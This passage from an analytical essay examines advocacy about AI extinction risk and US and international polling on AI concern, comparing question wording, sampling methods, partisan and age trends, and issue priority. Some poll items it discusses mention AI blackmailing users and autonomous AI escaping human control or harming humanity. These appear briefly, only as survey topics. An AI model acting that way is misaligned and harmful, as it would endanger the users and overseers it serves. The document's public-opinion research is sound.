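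In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says only that talking about distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones, and the evidence supports this. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, overstates the findings by citing the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. The laws passed against deepfakes while talk of extinction was growing are better evidence than the experiments about whether legislatures are distracted, although legislators might have passed more of these laws if they had heard less about extinction.

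### Plain speaking or nearer harms

Advocates who agree that AI could kill everyone disagree about whether to begin by saying so. ControlAI favours being direct, and its *2025 Impact report* describes informing lawmakers about superintelligence "without mincing words". According to the report, the group briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year, and more than 110 British lawmakers joined a coalition recognising superintelligence as a national security threat. ControlAI also takes credit for two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

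Seismic wants to start its messages with jobs and children. It judges messages by their appeal to the general public, because it expects governments to resist the industry only when many voters care about AI. A commenter in an EA Forum discussion, *Messages, frames and messengers*, similarly argues that governments respond to salient issues and that public engagement could bring regulation in time.

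ControlAI and Seismic could both be right about their own audiences. A lawmaker in a private briefing has time to ask how software could kill anyone, unlike someone glancing at an advertisement. ControlAI's results show that many legislators will listen to a blunt warning, but they don't show that a briefing about jobs would have led legislators to do less. Seismic tested what ordinary Americans prefer to read, so its results don't establish what would persuade a legislator.

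The two groups also need the public to support different things. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to compulsory safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They admit that such a campaign could achieve only age limits for chatbots. The LessWrong post on the British trial cites the Online Safety Act as a precedent, since concern about the death of one teenager, Molly Russell, contributed to a law covering far more than her case. But that law still concerns online platforms, so it does not show that a campaign about chatbots and children would produce controls on superintelligence.

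ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence, so testing and audits would not be enough for it. People who joined a campaign to protect their jobs would have no particular reason to support a ban. The participants in Engagious' first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so a group that wants only those policies may not need to mention extinction.

Message tests also measure a claim's appeal, not its truth. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng writes that he respects people who sincerely warn of extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them, but objects to organisations that survey the public to find messages that will turn it against AI. Environmental damage was the most effective message in the British trial, yet Ng argues that people already believe data centres are far worse for the environment than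 they are. If he is right, advocates who follow the test results could repeat a claim they know to be exaggerated.

Seismic can reply that lost jobs and harm to children are serious problems in their own right. People other than AI's critics also test messages. *Persuasion with Precision* (Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd, 2026) reports a randomised trial to find which arguments about AI change British adults' attitudes. The researchers' employer, the corporate consultancy Teneo, presents the work as a guide to "winning the AI argument".

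People may hear a plain warning about extinction without understanding the argument for it. In November 2026, MIRI launched a campaign with the advertising agency Don't Panic, including a video intended for cinemas. In *rcc's Shortform*, LessWrong user rcc (2026) complained that the video presents superintelligence as a threat to everything people love without defining it or explaining the threat. In rcc's view, the emotional appeal only convinces viewers that extinction would be bad, which they already believed. Another user replied that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and have heard the idea that AI could kill them. If so, a reminder may be enough for those viewers, but anyone new to the idea will have to visit the campaign's website to learn why they should be afraid.

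## Polls on AI risk over time

Pollsters asked Americans about AI and human survival years before anyone paid YouTubers to discuss it. In 2015, Monmouth University asked how worried people were that machines with artificial intelligence could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 44% were very or somewhat worried. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, 55% were. Worry rose between the two polls, but they don't show when or why.

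In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They described machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person, and asked how good or bad the effects would be. Only 12% chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. This doesn't show that fear had fallen from 44% three years earlier, because Zhang and Dafoe asked what people expected, and many people who worry about a disaster don't expect it to happen.

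Survey questions about AI have since multiplied. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* describes a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. But pollsters seldom repeat the same question every year, and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) calls long-run, comparable data on AI opinion "rare". *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of American and British surveys, found mixed evidence even on whether people were more positive or more negative about AI.

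### Likelihood, concern, excitement and harm

When the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 American registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Advocates and their opponents could both cite these polls accurately, since the results show that most Americans fear extinction and that most do not expect it.

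Other polls ask about AI in general. Pew Research Center asks whether its growing use in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited, and Quinnipiac and Gallup ask whether it does more harm than good. These are the main American results from 2026, including one from YouGov, an online polling company:

| Question | Poll | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | The Argument, May–June | 27% likely |
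| How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race? | YouGov, March–April | 45% very or somewhat |
| How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | Quinnipiac, September | 73% very or somewhat |
| Does AI's growing use make you more concerned or more excited? | Pew, June | 52% more concerned |
| Will AI do more good or more harm in your daily life? | Quinnipiac, March | 55% more harm |
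| Does AI do more good, more harm, or equal amounts? | Gallup, May | 39% more harm |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can reasonably be very concerned about it and still call it unlikely. Numerical estimates suggest that many people think this way. In the AI Impacts experiments, the median initial estimate was 11%, which few people would call likely.

The two polls also asked about concern differently. Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially threaten" survival, which is easier to worry about than YouGov's "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2026) also offered a "not sure" option, which 18% chose, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Among those who gave an opinion, 54% were concerned in YouGov's poll and 74% in Quinnipiac's, so the undecided account for less than a third of the gap in the overall results. The rest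 could come from the wording, the difference between telephone and online polling, or timing, since Quinnipiac's poll followed Jacob Coxon's widely reported resignation from Anthropic.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, concludes from the Quinnipiac result that most Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is a fair reading if any risk above zero counts, but it does not mean that most Americans fear AI escaping human control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried respondents more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing so. Many of the 73% may have been thinking of terrorists or hostile governments using AI.

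People also tend to say they are concerned about almost anything a pollster names. In its April poll, YouGov asked about 15 other possible effects of AI, from deepfakes to the loss of face-to-face contact, and at least 65% of respondents were concerned about each one. The 45% who were concerned about AI ending the human race is low by comparison, though it represents more than 100 million adults.

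Answers about what is "likely" are also hard to interpret. In 2023 YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, and 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. But 62% said the same of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. It's doubtful that a quarter of Americans expect aliens to wipe out humanity, so some respondents probably take "somewhat likely" to mean "possible", and others may be inclined to say yes to any question. The 27% in The Argument's poll could include many such people. It also can't show that belief in extinction by AI has fallen since 2023, because the two polls asked different questions of different groups.

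Pollsters can reduce this problem by limiting how many answers respondents can select, so that someone who would call every disaster likely has to leave most of them out. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked respondents to select up to three of the most likely causes of extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change with 34% and a pandemic with 26%. But someone who thinks every cause is very unlikely can still select three, so this format measures which dangers people think are more likely than others, not whether they think any of them is likely.

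Naming AI in a poll question may itself affect how people answer. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. This was four points lower than the figure for AI alone, even though "a technology" also covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the absence of any increase suggests that respondents don't mentally list technologies when they answer, and that the word "AI" reminds them of a particular danger in a way that "technology" doesn't.

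### Middle answers

Responses to the questions about harm and excitement depend heavily on whether people can choose a middle answer. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026, 52% chose the middle answer, "equal amounts of harm and good", while 39% chose more harm and 9% chose more good. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer in March, and 55% chose more harm and 34% chose more good.

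Pessimists outnumber optimists by more than four to one in Gallup's poll, but by less than two to one in Quinnipiac's. If the two samples held similar views, people who would choose a middle answer lean slightly towards "good" when there isn't one. But part of the difference must come from the questions themselves, because Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives and Gallup asked about AI's effects in general. People are usually more hopeful about themselves than about everyone else. In YouGov's April poll, 46% expected AI to have a negative effect on society, but only 28% expected a negative effect on their own lives.

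Pew Research Center (2026) found the same pattern in February. In that poll, 40% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one, while 31% expected a negative effect on themselves and 23% a positive one.

Roser compared five recent surveys to see whether their wording changed the overall result. All five used random samples, and in each one more Americans were negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap is not settled. In Pew's survey, negative answers outnumbered positive ones by more than five to one, partly because 37% chose the middle answer.

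Pew's question also makes respondents weigh concern against excitement. Someone terrified of superintelligence and thrilled by new medicines would have to answer "equally concerned and excited", as would someone with no strong feelings. Quinnipiac University Poll asked about concern and excitement separately in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March release with the same title as the September one, so these two people would give different answers. Quinnipiac still found more concern than excitement.

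These general questions can't replace a question about AGI risk, because different people worry about different things. In February and March 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 34% of heavy AI users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 47% of light users and 46% of people who didn't use it. But frequent users were more worried about extinction in YouGov's 2023 poll, where 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them.

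Perhaps frequent use makes people more impressed by AI, and therefore both more hopeful and more afraid of what it might become. But frequent users in 2023 were early adopters, who were more likely than most people to have read warnings about extinction. A survey from late 2024 fits either explanation. It found that 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it ending the human race, compared with 36% of everyone, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*

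### Who answers the polls

Pollsters find respondents in two main ways. One is to choose people at random, which gives a probability sample, for example by dialling random telephone numbers, as Quinnipiac does, or writing to random addresses. Pew and Gallup recruit standing panels at random and then question the members online. The other is to use an opt-in panel, which people sign up for themselves. YouGov does this, and selects and weights respondents to resemble the population in characteristics such as age, education and past votes.

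Weighting can correct for a panel with too few young people, but not for young panel members who differ from other young people. Roser left opt-in polls out of his comparison for this reason. In one that he cites, a fifth of American respondents under 30 called the Holocaust a myth. Only 3% did so when Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel. People who click through a survey without reading it can make a rare belief look common. If one respondent in ten picks "yes" or "no" at random, a belief that nobody holds will appear to have 5% support.

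This could inflate the number of people who call extinction likely. It would distort a result near 50% less, because random answers to a two-option question also average 50%. But the opt-in poll put concern about human survival at 45%, against 73% in Quinnipiac's telephone poll. An advocate who distrusts online panels therefore has no reason to prefer the lower figure.

Published margins of error cover only some of this uncertainty. YouGov gives a margin of 3.8 points for its April poll of 1,099 people. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 3.0. YouGov's margin is larger because it weights the answers, so some people's count for far more than others'. The poll is therefore about as precise as a random sample of 665 people. The margin doesn't account for the possibility that people who join online panels think differently from those who don't.

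Earlier questions can also influence answers to later ones. YouGov asked its April respondents about the end of the human race after asking them about deepfakes, harmful weapons, conscious machines and the military's use of deadly force. By then, many would have been thinking about what could go wrong. YouGov could measure this effect by asking half the sample about extinction first.

### Polls that advocates commission

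Groups that want stricter regulation of AI pay for many of the polls that journalists quote. In a typical question, Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked 2,000 adults whether they thought AI could be put to dangerous uses within a few years, and gave making biological or nuclear weapons and blackmailing users as examples. Of those surveyed, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure.

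Surprisingly few respondents said yes, given that almost anything could be used dangerously and the question includes frightening examples but no reason to answer no. The question also combines misuse by people, such as making weapons, with blackmail, which could mean either a criminal using a chatbot or a system acting on its own. Questions that ask people to agree with a statement tend to produce too much agreement, because some respondents agree to be polite and others because it takes less thought. A fairer version would ask which of two opposing statements came closer to the respondent's view.

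Demand Progress also asked whether companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them, without mentioning any drawback of such a rule. Quinnipiac did mention a drawback when it asked about independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% still supported them. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. So most people do want more regulation, as the advocates' polls found, regardless of how those polls were worded.

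The choice of sample can matter as well. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from web panels for its *AI Toplines* (2026). *AI Principles* (2026), a poll for the Future of Life Institute, used a similar sample of 1,004. Polling likely voters makes sense if the aim is to influence politicians, but they are a smaller and generally older group than all adults. Both polls gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks, which should reduce the effect of careless answers. The Future of Life Institute's poll has a margin of error of 4.7 points, about what a random sample of 435 people would give.

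A sponsor influences a poll most by choosing which questions to ask before fieldwork and which answers to announce afterward. Organizations other than advocacy groups also leave results out. YouGov's April release, for example, states that 55 questions from the survey went unreported. But a group with a cause has more reason to omit a disappointing result. Readers can best protect themselves by looking for an independent poll with similar wording.

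### Five series

The clearest evidence of change comes from polls that have repeated a question. McClain and Park (2026) report the longest such series, from Pew, in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) includes an earlier result for its question on harm. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports a recent AP-NORC figure on whether AI is developing too fast, but a single result can't show a trend.

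| Poll | Share who say | Results | Sample in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | More concerned than excited | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) | 3,488 adults, 22–28 June |
| Gallup | More harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) | 3,270 adults, 4–11 May |
| Quinnipiac | More harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) | 1,397 adults, 19–23 March |
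| YouGov | Concerned about AI ending the human race | 36% (late 2024), 45% (April 2026) | 1,099 adult citizens, 31 March–2 April |
| AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | 64% (October 2026) | Adults |

The late 2024 figure in YouGov's row comes from MarketingProfs, whose survey of 1,110 adults used YouGov's wording. If a company other than YouGov ran that survey, a difference in method could explain part of the nine-point rise. The true starting point was also probably higher than 36%. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives said they were concerned, so the national figure that year was most likely in the 40s. Concern about extinction seems to have dropped by the end of 2024 and then recovered.

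In Pew's series, by contrast, the share of people more concerned than excited rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly moved since. About two-thirds of the increase corresponds to a fall in the middle answer, from 46% to 36%, and the rest to a fall in excitement. Changes in question wording can't easily explain the jump. Roser points out that Pew's 2021 question gave a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", but the 2021 and 2022 results are only a point apart.

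Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, millions of people tried ChatGPT, and prominent researchers and executives publicly warned about the risk of human extinction from AI. Pew's annual figures can't separate the effects of these two developments. The jump came before the paid creator campaigns, which began at the end of 2024, and Pew's measure has since risen only from 51% to 52%.

Quinnipiac and Gallup, by contrast, recorded a clear change between 2025 and 2026. The share of people expecting more harm than good from AI rose by 11 points in Quinnipiac's poll and by eight in Gallup's. The timing is consistent with creators' influence, but the safety channels could have caused a rise of that size only if their viewers had persuaded a great many other people. More than 250 million adults live in the United States, so 11 points amounts to over 27 million people, while AI in Context's most popular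 film had about ten million views worldwide.

Answers to Quinnipiac's other questions suggest a more ordinary cause, such as AI's growing abilities or news of layoffs. Over the same 11 months, the share of Americans who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. Among employed people, the share worried that AI would make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%; it had been 24% in 2023. In 2026, Pew and Gallup also found more people expecting job losses than in their previous surveys. Fears about work and about AI in general rose together, as they would if people were reacting to either cause. Frame's fellows and other creators also made videos about jobs, so they may have contributed to both increases.

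In Quinnipiac's polls, the share answering "more good than harm" fell four points, from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell seven, from 18% to 11%. The simplest explanation is that most of the new pessimists had been undecided. However, Quinnipiac surveyed a new sample each time, so shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

### Young adults

The flat line in Pew's series since 2023 hides two opposite trends:

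| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Concern among adults under 30 rose by 16 points in two years, while concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell by 12 points in three years. McClain and Park emphasise the rise among younger adults, but the national figure would have gone up if concern had not fallen in the older group. Gallup found a similar rise among the young, with the share who thought AI did more harm than good increasing from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Two pollsters with separate panels are unlikely to have found the same large change by chance.

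Young adults watch a lot of online video, so any effect of creators ought to appear among them first. They are also looking for their first jobs, which could explain their concern about AI instead. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, and Gallup found a 13-point rise in a single year. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that even younger adults take a mostly negative view of AI and of how fast it is advancing. To tell the two explanations apart, a pollster would have to ask young people which creators they follow as well as what they think about AI. If concern had risen as much among those who follow no one on the subject, jobs would be the better explanation.

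### The political split

In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned about AI ending humanity, at 42% and 45%. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The one-point drop among conservatives is too small to be meaningful. Chance can't explain the 19-point rise among liberals, since even with only 250 liberals in each poll the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 points.

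The rise among liberals may be recent. YouGov's national figure in April 2026 was 45%, about the same as the figures for both camps in 2023. If 61% of liberals were already concerned by April, concern must have fallen in another group.

Other polls show a split of anywhere between five and 24 points, depending on the question:

- **Very serious risks.** 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in September 2026, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).
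- **More concerned than excited.** Roser reports 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans in Pew's June survey. A year earlier the parties were level, at 51% and 50%, in Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, and before that Republicans had been the more concerned.
- **Advancing too quickly.** 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents agreed in a poll by YouGov (2026) that ended on 1 June.

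Large majorities of both parties want AI to slow down, though Democrats are much more likely to choose the most strongly worded answers about its dangers. YouGov's comparison of liberals with conservatives tends to show a wider gap than a comparison by party would, because it leaves out each party's moderates.

The change of government in January 2025 probably explains part of the split. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024, and that Democrats now have almost no favourable view of them. It links this to the new administration, which promotes AI and has reversed earlier federal oversight. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had also become more likely than Republicans to doubt that the government could regulate AI effectively. A liberal who trusted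 officials in 2023 to keep AI companies in check has reason to be more worried if those officials have left, even if their opinion of the technology hasn't changed.

Conservatives did not become less worried about extinction after their side won, although they should have if people simply worried more when the other party was in power. Perhaps AI's progress alarmed everyone, but the administration's enthusiasm reassured conservatives by about the same amount. Or the new policies may have had no effect on conservatives, and something else, such as the companies' closeness to the administration, may have alarmed liberals.

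Some liberals may also be using the question to express dislike of AI executives. A pollster could check this by asking for a numerical chance of extinction. If liberals and conservatives gave similar numbers but said they were "concerned" to different degrees, the split would mainly reflect feelings. A change of administration would be another test, since concern based on who is in charge should then fall among liberals and rise among conservatives.

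The Washington Times also reports that 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. This is hard to reconcile with Pew's surveys, in which excitement about AI fell slightly. People are poor judges of how their own views have changed because they have to remember what they used to think, so comparing answers from two dates is more reliable.

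### The United States and other countries

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, most Americans consider its current effect on society mixed, while 35% call it negative and 10% positive. Ipsos' 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

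In 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked adults how they feel about AI, more expressed positive feelings than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Gallup also found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, and called this the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

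Wording matters abroad too. In September 2026, Pew published its own survey of 37 countries, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes widespread pessimism about AI's effect on employment and inequality. People can like using a chatbot and still expect AI to put people out of work. Large surveys from that month therefore support both optimistic and pessimistic descriptions of world opinion on AI.

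The national differences suggest that using AI is not enough to make people enthusiastic about it. They are weaker evidence about creators' influence, because rich Western countries have more AI users, more office jobs that AI could replace and more English-speaking viewers, and the effects of these factors are hard to separate. People in some countries are also more willing than others to choose positive or extreme answers in surveys. None of these three surveys was about extinction.

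Britain is a closer comparison, though its public hears many of the same warnings as Americans. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, an article prompted by the warnings of September 2026, reported that worry was growing there too. In a daily poll that month, *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic" or "unrealistic" prospect. Someone who sees a 5% chance might well call that realistic, so the answers would not be comparable with the 27% of American voters in The Argument's poll who think extinction is likely.

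Britain also has its own campaigners, such as ControlAI, so British polls can't show what happens to public opinion without them. Japan, where people watch fewer English-language videos, would be a better test if a pollster there asked YouGov's extinction question every year.

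## Surveys of priority, knowledge and sources of information

Many people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction don't rank AI among their top political issues. In The Argument's poll of registered voters, 27% said extinction by AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain adds that exactly a quarter of all voters polled called extinction likely and left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% who called extinction likely and put AI in their top two.

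Those 2% are about 7% of the voters who expected extinction. Among everyone else, 5% or 6% made AI a priority, and rounding in the published figures could account for the whole difference. So voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to prioritise AI. About two-thirds of the voters who prioritised AI didn't expect extinction, and presumably cared about something else, such as jobs.

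The Argument has no obvious reason to exaggerate this gap. Jain (2026) says in *Four things I changed my mind on after a year of polling* that experts from across the political spectrum review the wording of the magazine's questions and that it publishes everything it asks. But these precautions can't stop respondents from agreeing too readily with a question.

The Seismic Foundation found a similar gap in June 2025, when it surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Yet around 60% of people in this and other polls said they were concerned about losing control of AI.

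Seismic's finding that existential risk ranks last among AI harms comes from its later message test, not the five-country survey. The test measured which messages people found compelling, not what worried them most. Neither study shows that people worry less about extinction than about every other AI harm.

### How the question changes AI's rank

AI seems far more important to voters in some polls than in others, mostly because pollsters measure importance differently. Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) gives the answers to an open question, in which voters had to think of an issue themselves. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports two polls from October in which pollsters named the issues:

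| What voters had to do | Poll in 2026 | Result for AI | Result for another issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose their top two issues | The Argument, May–June | 6% | Not given |
| Name the one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss | Pew, July | Under 4% | 29% economy |
| Say which issues were among the most important to their vote | AP-NORC, October | 35% | 85% economy |
| Say whether an issue was extremely important to their vote | Gallup, October | 30% (building data centres) | 47% Iran |

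The Argument and AP-NORC asked different questions, so the 35% does not mean that AI became six times as important between June and October. If every voter thought AI was the third most important issue, The Argument would have recorded 0%, while AP-NORC could have recorded 100%. AP-NORC also surveyed all adults, not just registered voters. AP-NORC's figure is the better guide to how many people care about AI at all, and The Argument's to how many would rank it above nearly every other issue.

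Even the higher figure is low compared with those for other issues. In the AP-NORC poll, AI came well behind the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the Iran war (64%), only two weeks after Quinnipiac found 73% of adults concerned about human survival. Other pollsters found similar priorities that month. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote, and *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) places the economy, health care and the Iran war at the top of Gallup's list.

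AI may be rising from a low place among the public's priorities. In a poll reported in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, it ranked 29th of 39 issues but had risen in importance more than any other. Issues near the bottom have the most room to rise, and the poll doesn't show which of AI's dangers people had in mind.

A list of issues can also make concern about AI harder to see. A voter who fears losing a job to a chatbot may choose "the economy" or "unemployment". Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that most people see AI as one of a larger set of pressures making life less stable. If so, AI's low rank understates how much people care about its effects on work. It probably doesn't understate their concern about extinction, because no other heading on a typical list covers it.

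### Why people who expect extinction rank it low

Some voters may have said extinction was likely without believing it, as some Americans probably did when YouGov asked them about an alien invasion. The Argument's figures fit this explanation, because a belief held only while answering a question should have little effect on someone's priorities. A pollster could test this by asking the same people again a month later. If many of the 27% changed their answer without having heard anything new, their original answers didn't reflect a firm belief.

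More pressing concerns explain well why voters who worry about AI but think disaster unlikely give it low priority. Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction and can't pay the rent might sensibly choose the cost of living and health care as their top two issues. Such concerns don't explain as well why a voter would rank grocery prices above an event they expect to kill their family.

That ranking would make more sense if the voter expected extinction in 200 years. Pollsters can ask about timing. In an April 2023 survey published on the EA Forum, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults separately about extinction within 10 years and within 50. If distance in time explains the gap, people who expect extinction within 10 years should rank AI much higher than people who expect it later.

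Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, favour a related explanation, that people see the danger as theoretical until AI affects their own lives. They note that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries but make exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. This gives their explanation some support, but factory workers were losing jobs to machines long before ChatGPT, so the exception for manufacturing may have little to do with AI.

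Interest in data centres also supports their argument. In Gallup's October poll, 30% of registered voters called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote, and 72% of adults in Quinnipiac's September poll opposed having an AI data centre in their community. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address". But data centres also raise fears about electricity bills, so people may care about them because of their cost as well as their visibility.

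Personal experience may affect how much people worry about AI less than it affects the priority they give it. *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a study in which researchers asked Americans in October 2025 about 16 possible concerns. Clearer Thinking reports that participants divided almost evenly over AI's effects on their own lives, with 36% choosing one of the two lowest levels of concern and 35% one of the two highest. They were more concerned about its effects on society. People can evidently worry about harms they don't expect to suffer themselves, but such worries may not decide their vote.

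Jain compares AI to abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights nationally, was unpopular before it happened, but polls gave little warning of how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022. Voters could likewise suddenly make AI a priority after something goes wrong. The comparison fits job losses better than extinction, because voters can experience job losses and then punish politicians for them. Voters would have to act on extinction risk beforehand, so a smaller accident would have to persuade them that a much larger one was possible. Yank-Jacobs worries that voters won't care until there is a crisis.

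Helplessness is the remaining explanation, and most of the available data concern something slightly different:

- **Pace and planning.** Blue Rose Research found that 57% of Americans think the world is moving too fast for them to keep up, and that 79% worry that the government has no plan for managing the loss of entire industries.
- **Trust.** Quinnipiac University Poll found in September that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.
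- **Government effort.** Most voters in an October Reuters/Ipsos poll thought the administration and Congress weren't taking AI's risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

Distrust might make people give up, or make them angry enough to vote on the issue. Most voters in the Reuters/Ipsos poll also wanted the government to write new regulations. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. These respondents may believe restraint is possible or simply wish for it. Pollsters could ask people who expect extinction whether their vote could make any difference. If helplessness leads people to give AI a lower priority, those who answer no should be less likely to rank it highly.

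Shallow agreement has the most direct support of the four explanations, because The Argument's figures show little connection between expecting extinction and prioritising AI. But feeling helpless or believing the risk is far off could produce the same pattern, and these explanations can all apply to the same voter.

### What people know, and what they fear in their own words

Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew, told 80,000 Hours that 95% of American adults say they have heard or read at least a little about AI. They could give that answer without knowing what AGI or superintelligence means. Yam said that Pew avoids technical terms such as "algorithmic bias" in its questions. Even "AI recognises patterns in data" might confuse a retired person who rarely uses a computer.

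Other pollsters use the specialist terms. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. Some respondents may have been thinking of a system that could outwit every government, and others of a better version of ChatGPT. The pollster could test how much this matters by giving a definition to a random half of the respondents. Similar levels of opposition in both halves would suggest that having a precise definition makes little difference to voters' overall opinion.

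Asking people whether they have heard of AGI would be a poor test of knowledge, because some would say yes to avoid looking ignorant. Pollsters can detect this by also asking about an invented term. They would learn more by asking people to explain AGI in their own words, although they would have to allow for experts' disagreements about the definition when marking the answers. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026) shows that such a survey is practical. In March and April 2026, the firm recorded 1,087 adults answering open questions about AI aloud, then transcribed and categorised their answers.

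Pew used open questions to find out why people think AI is dangerous. In its 2025 survey of more than 5,000 adults, 57% rated AI's risks to society as high or very high, and Pew asked them to explain. The last column converts each result into a share of all adults:

| Reason for rating the risks high | Share of those asked | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker human abilities and connections | 27% | 15% |
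| Inaccurate information | 18% | 10% |
| Loss of control | 17% | 10% |
| Misuse by people | 11% | 6% |
| Job losses | 9% | 5% |

About one adult in ten therefore raised loss of control unprompted. That is far below the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival, but it is probably a better estimate of how many people already had the subject in mind. It may still overstate fear of AGI. One respondent whom Yam quoted on the theme of control worried that society would regulate AI too slowly, which could lead to many problems short of a takeover.

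The low figure for jobs is surprising, because the message about jobs did best in Seismic's test. Perhaps people think of unemployment as a risk to themselves and named something larger when Pew asked about society. Or a message about jobs may appeal to people who wouldn't have raised the subject themselves. In either case, campaigners can't assume the most persuasive message is about what already worries people most.

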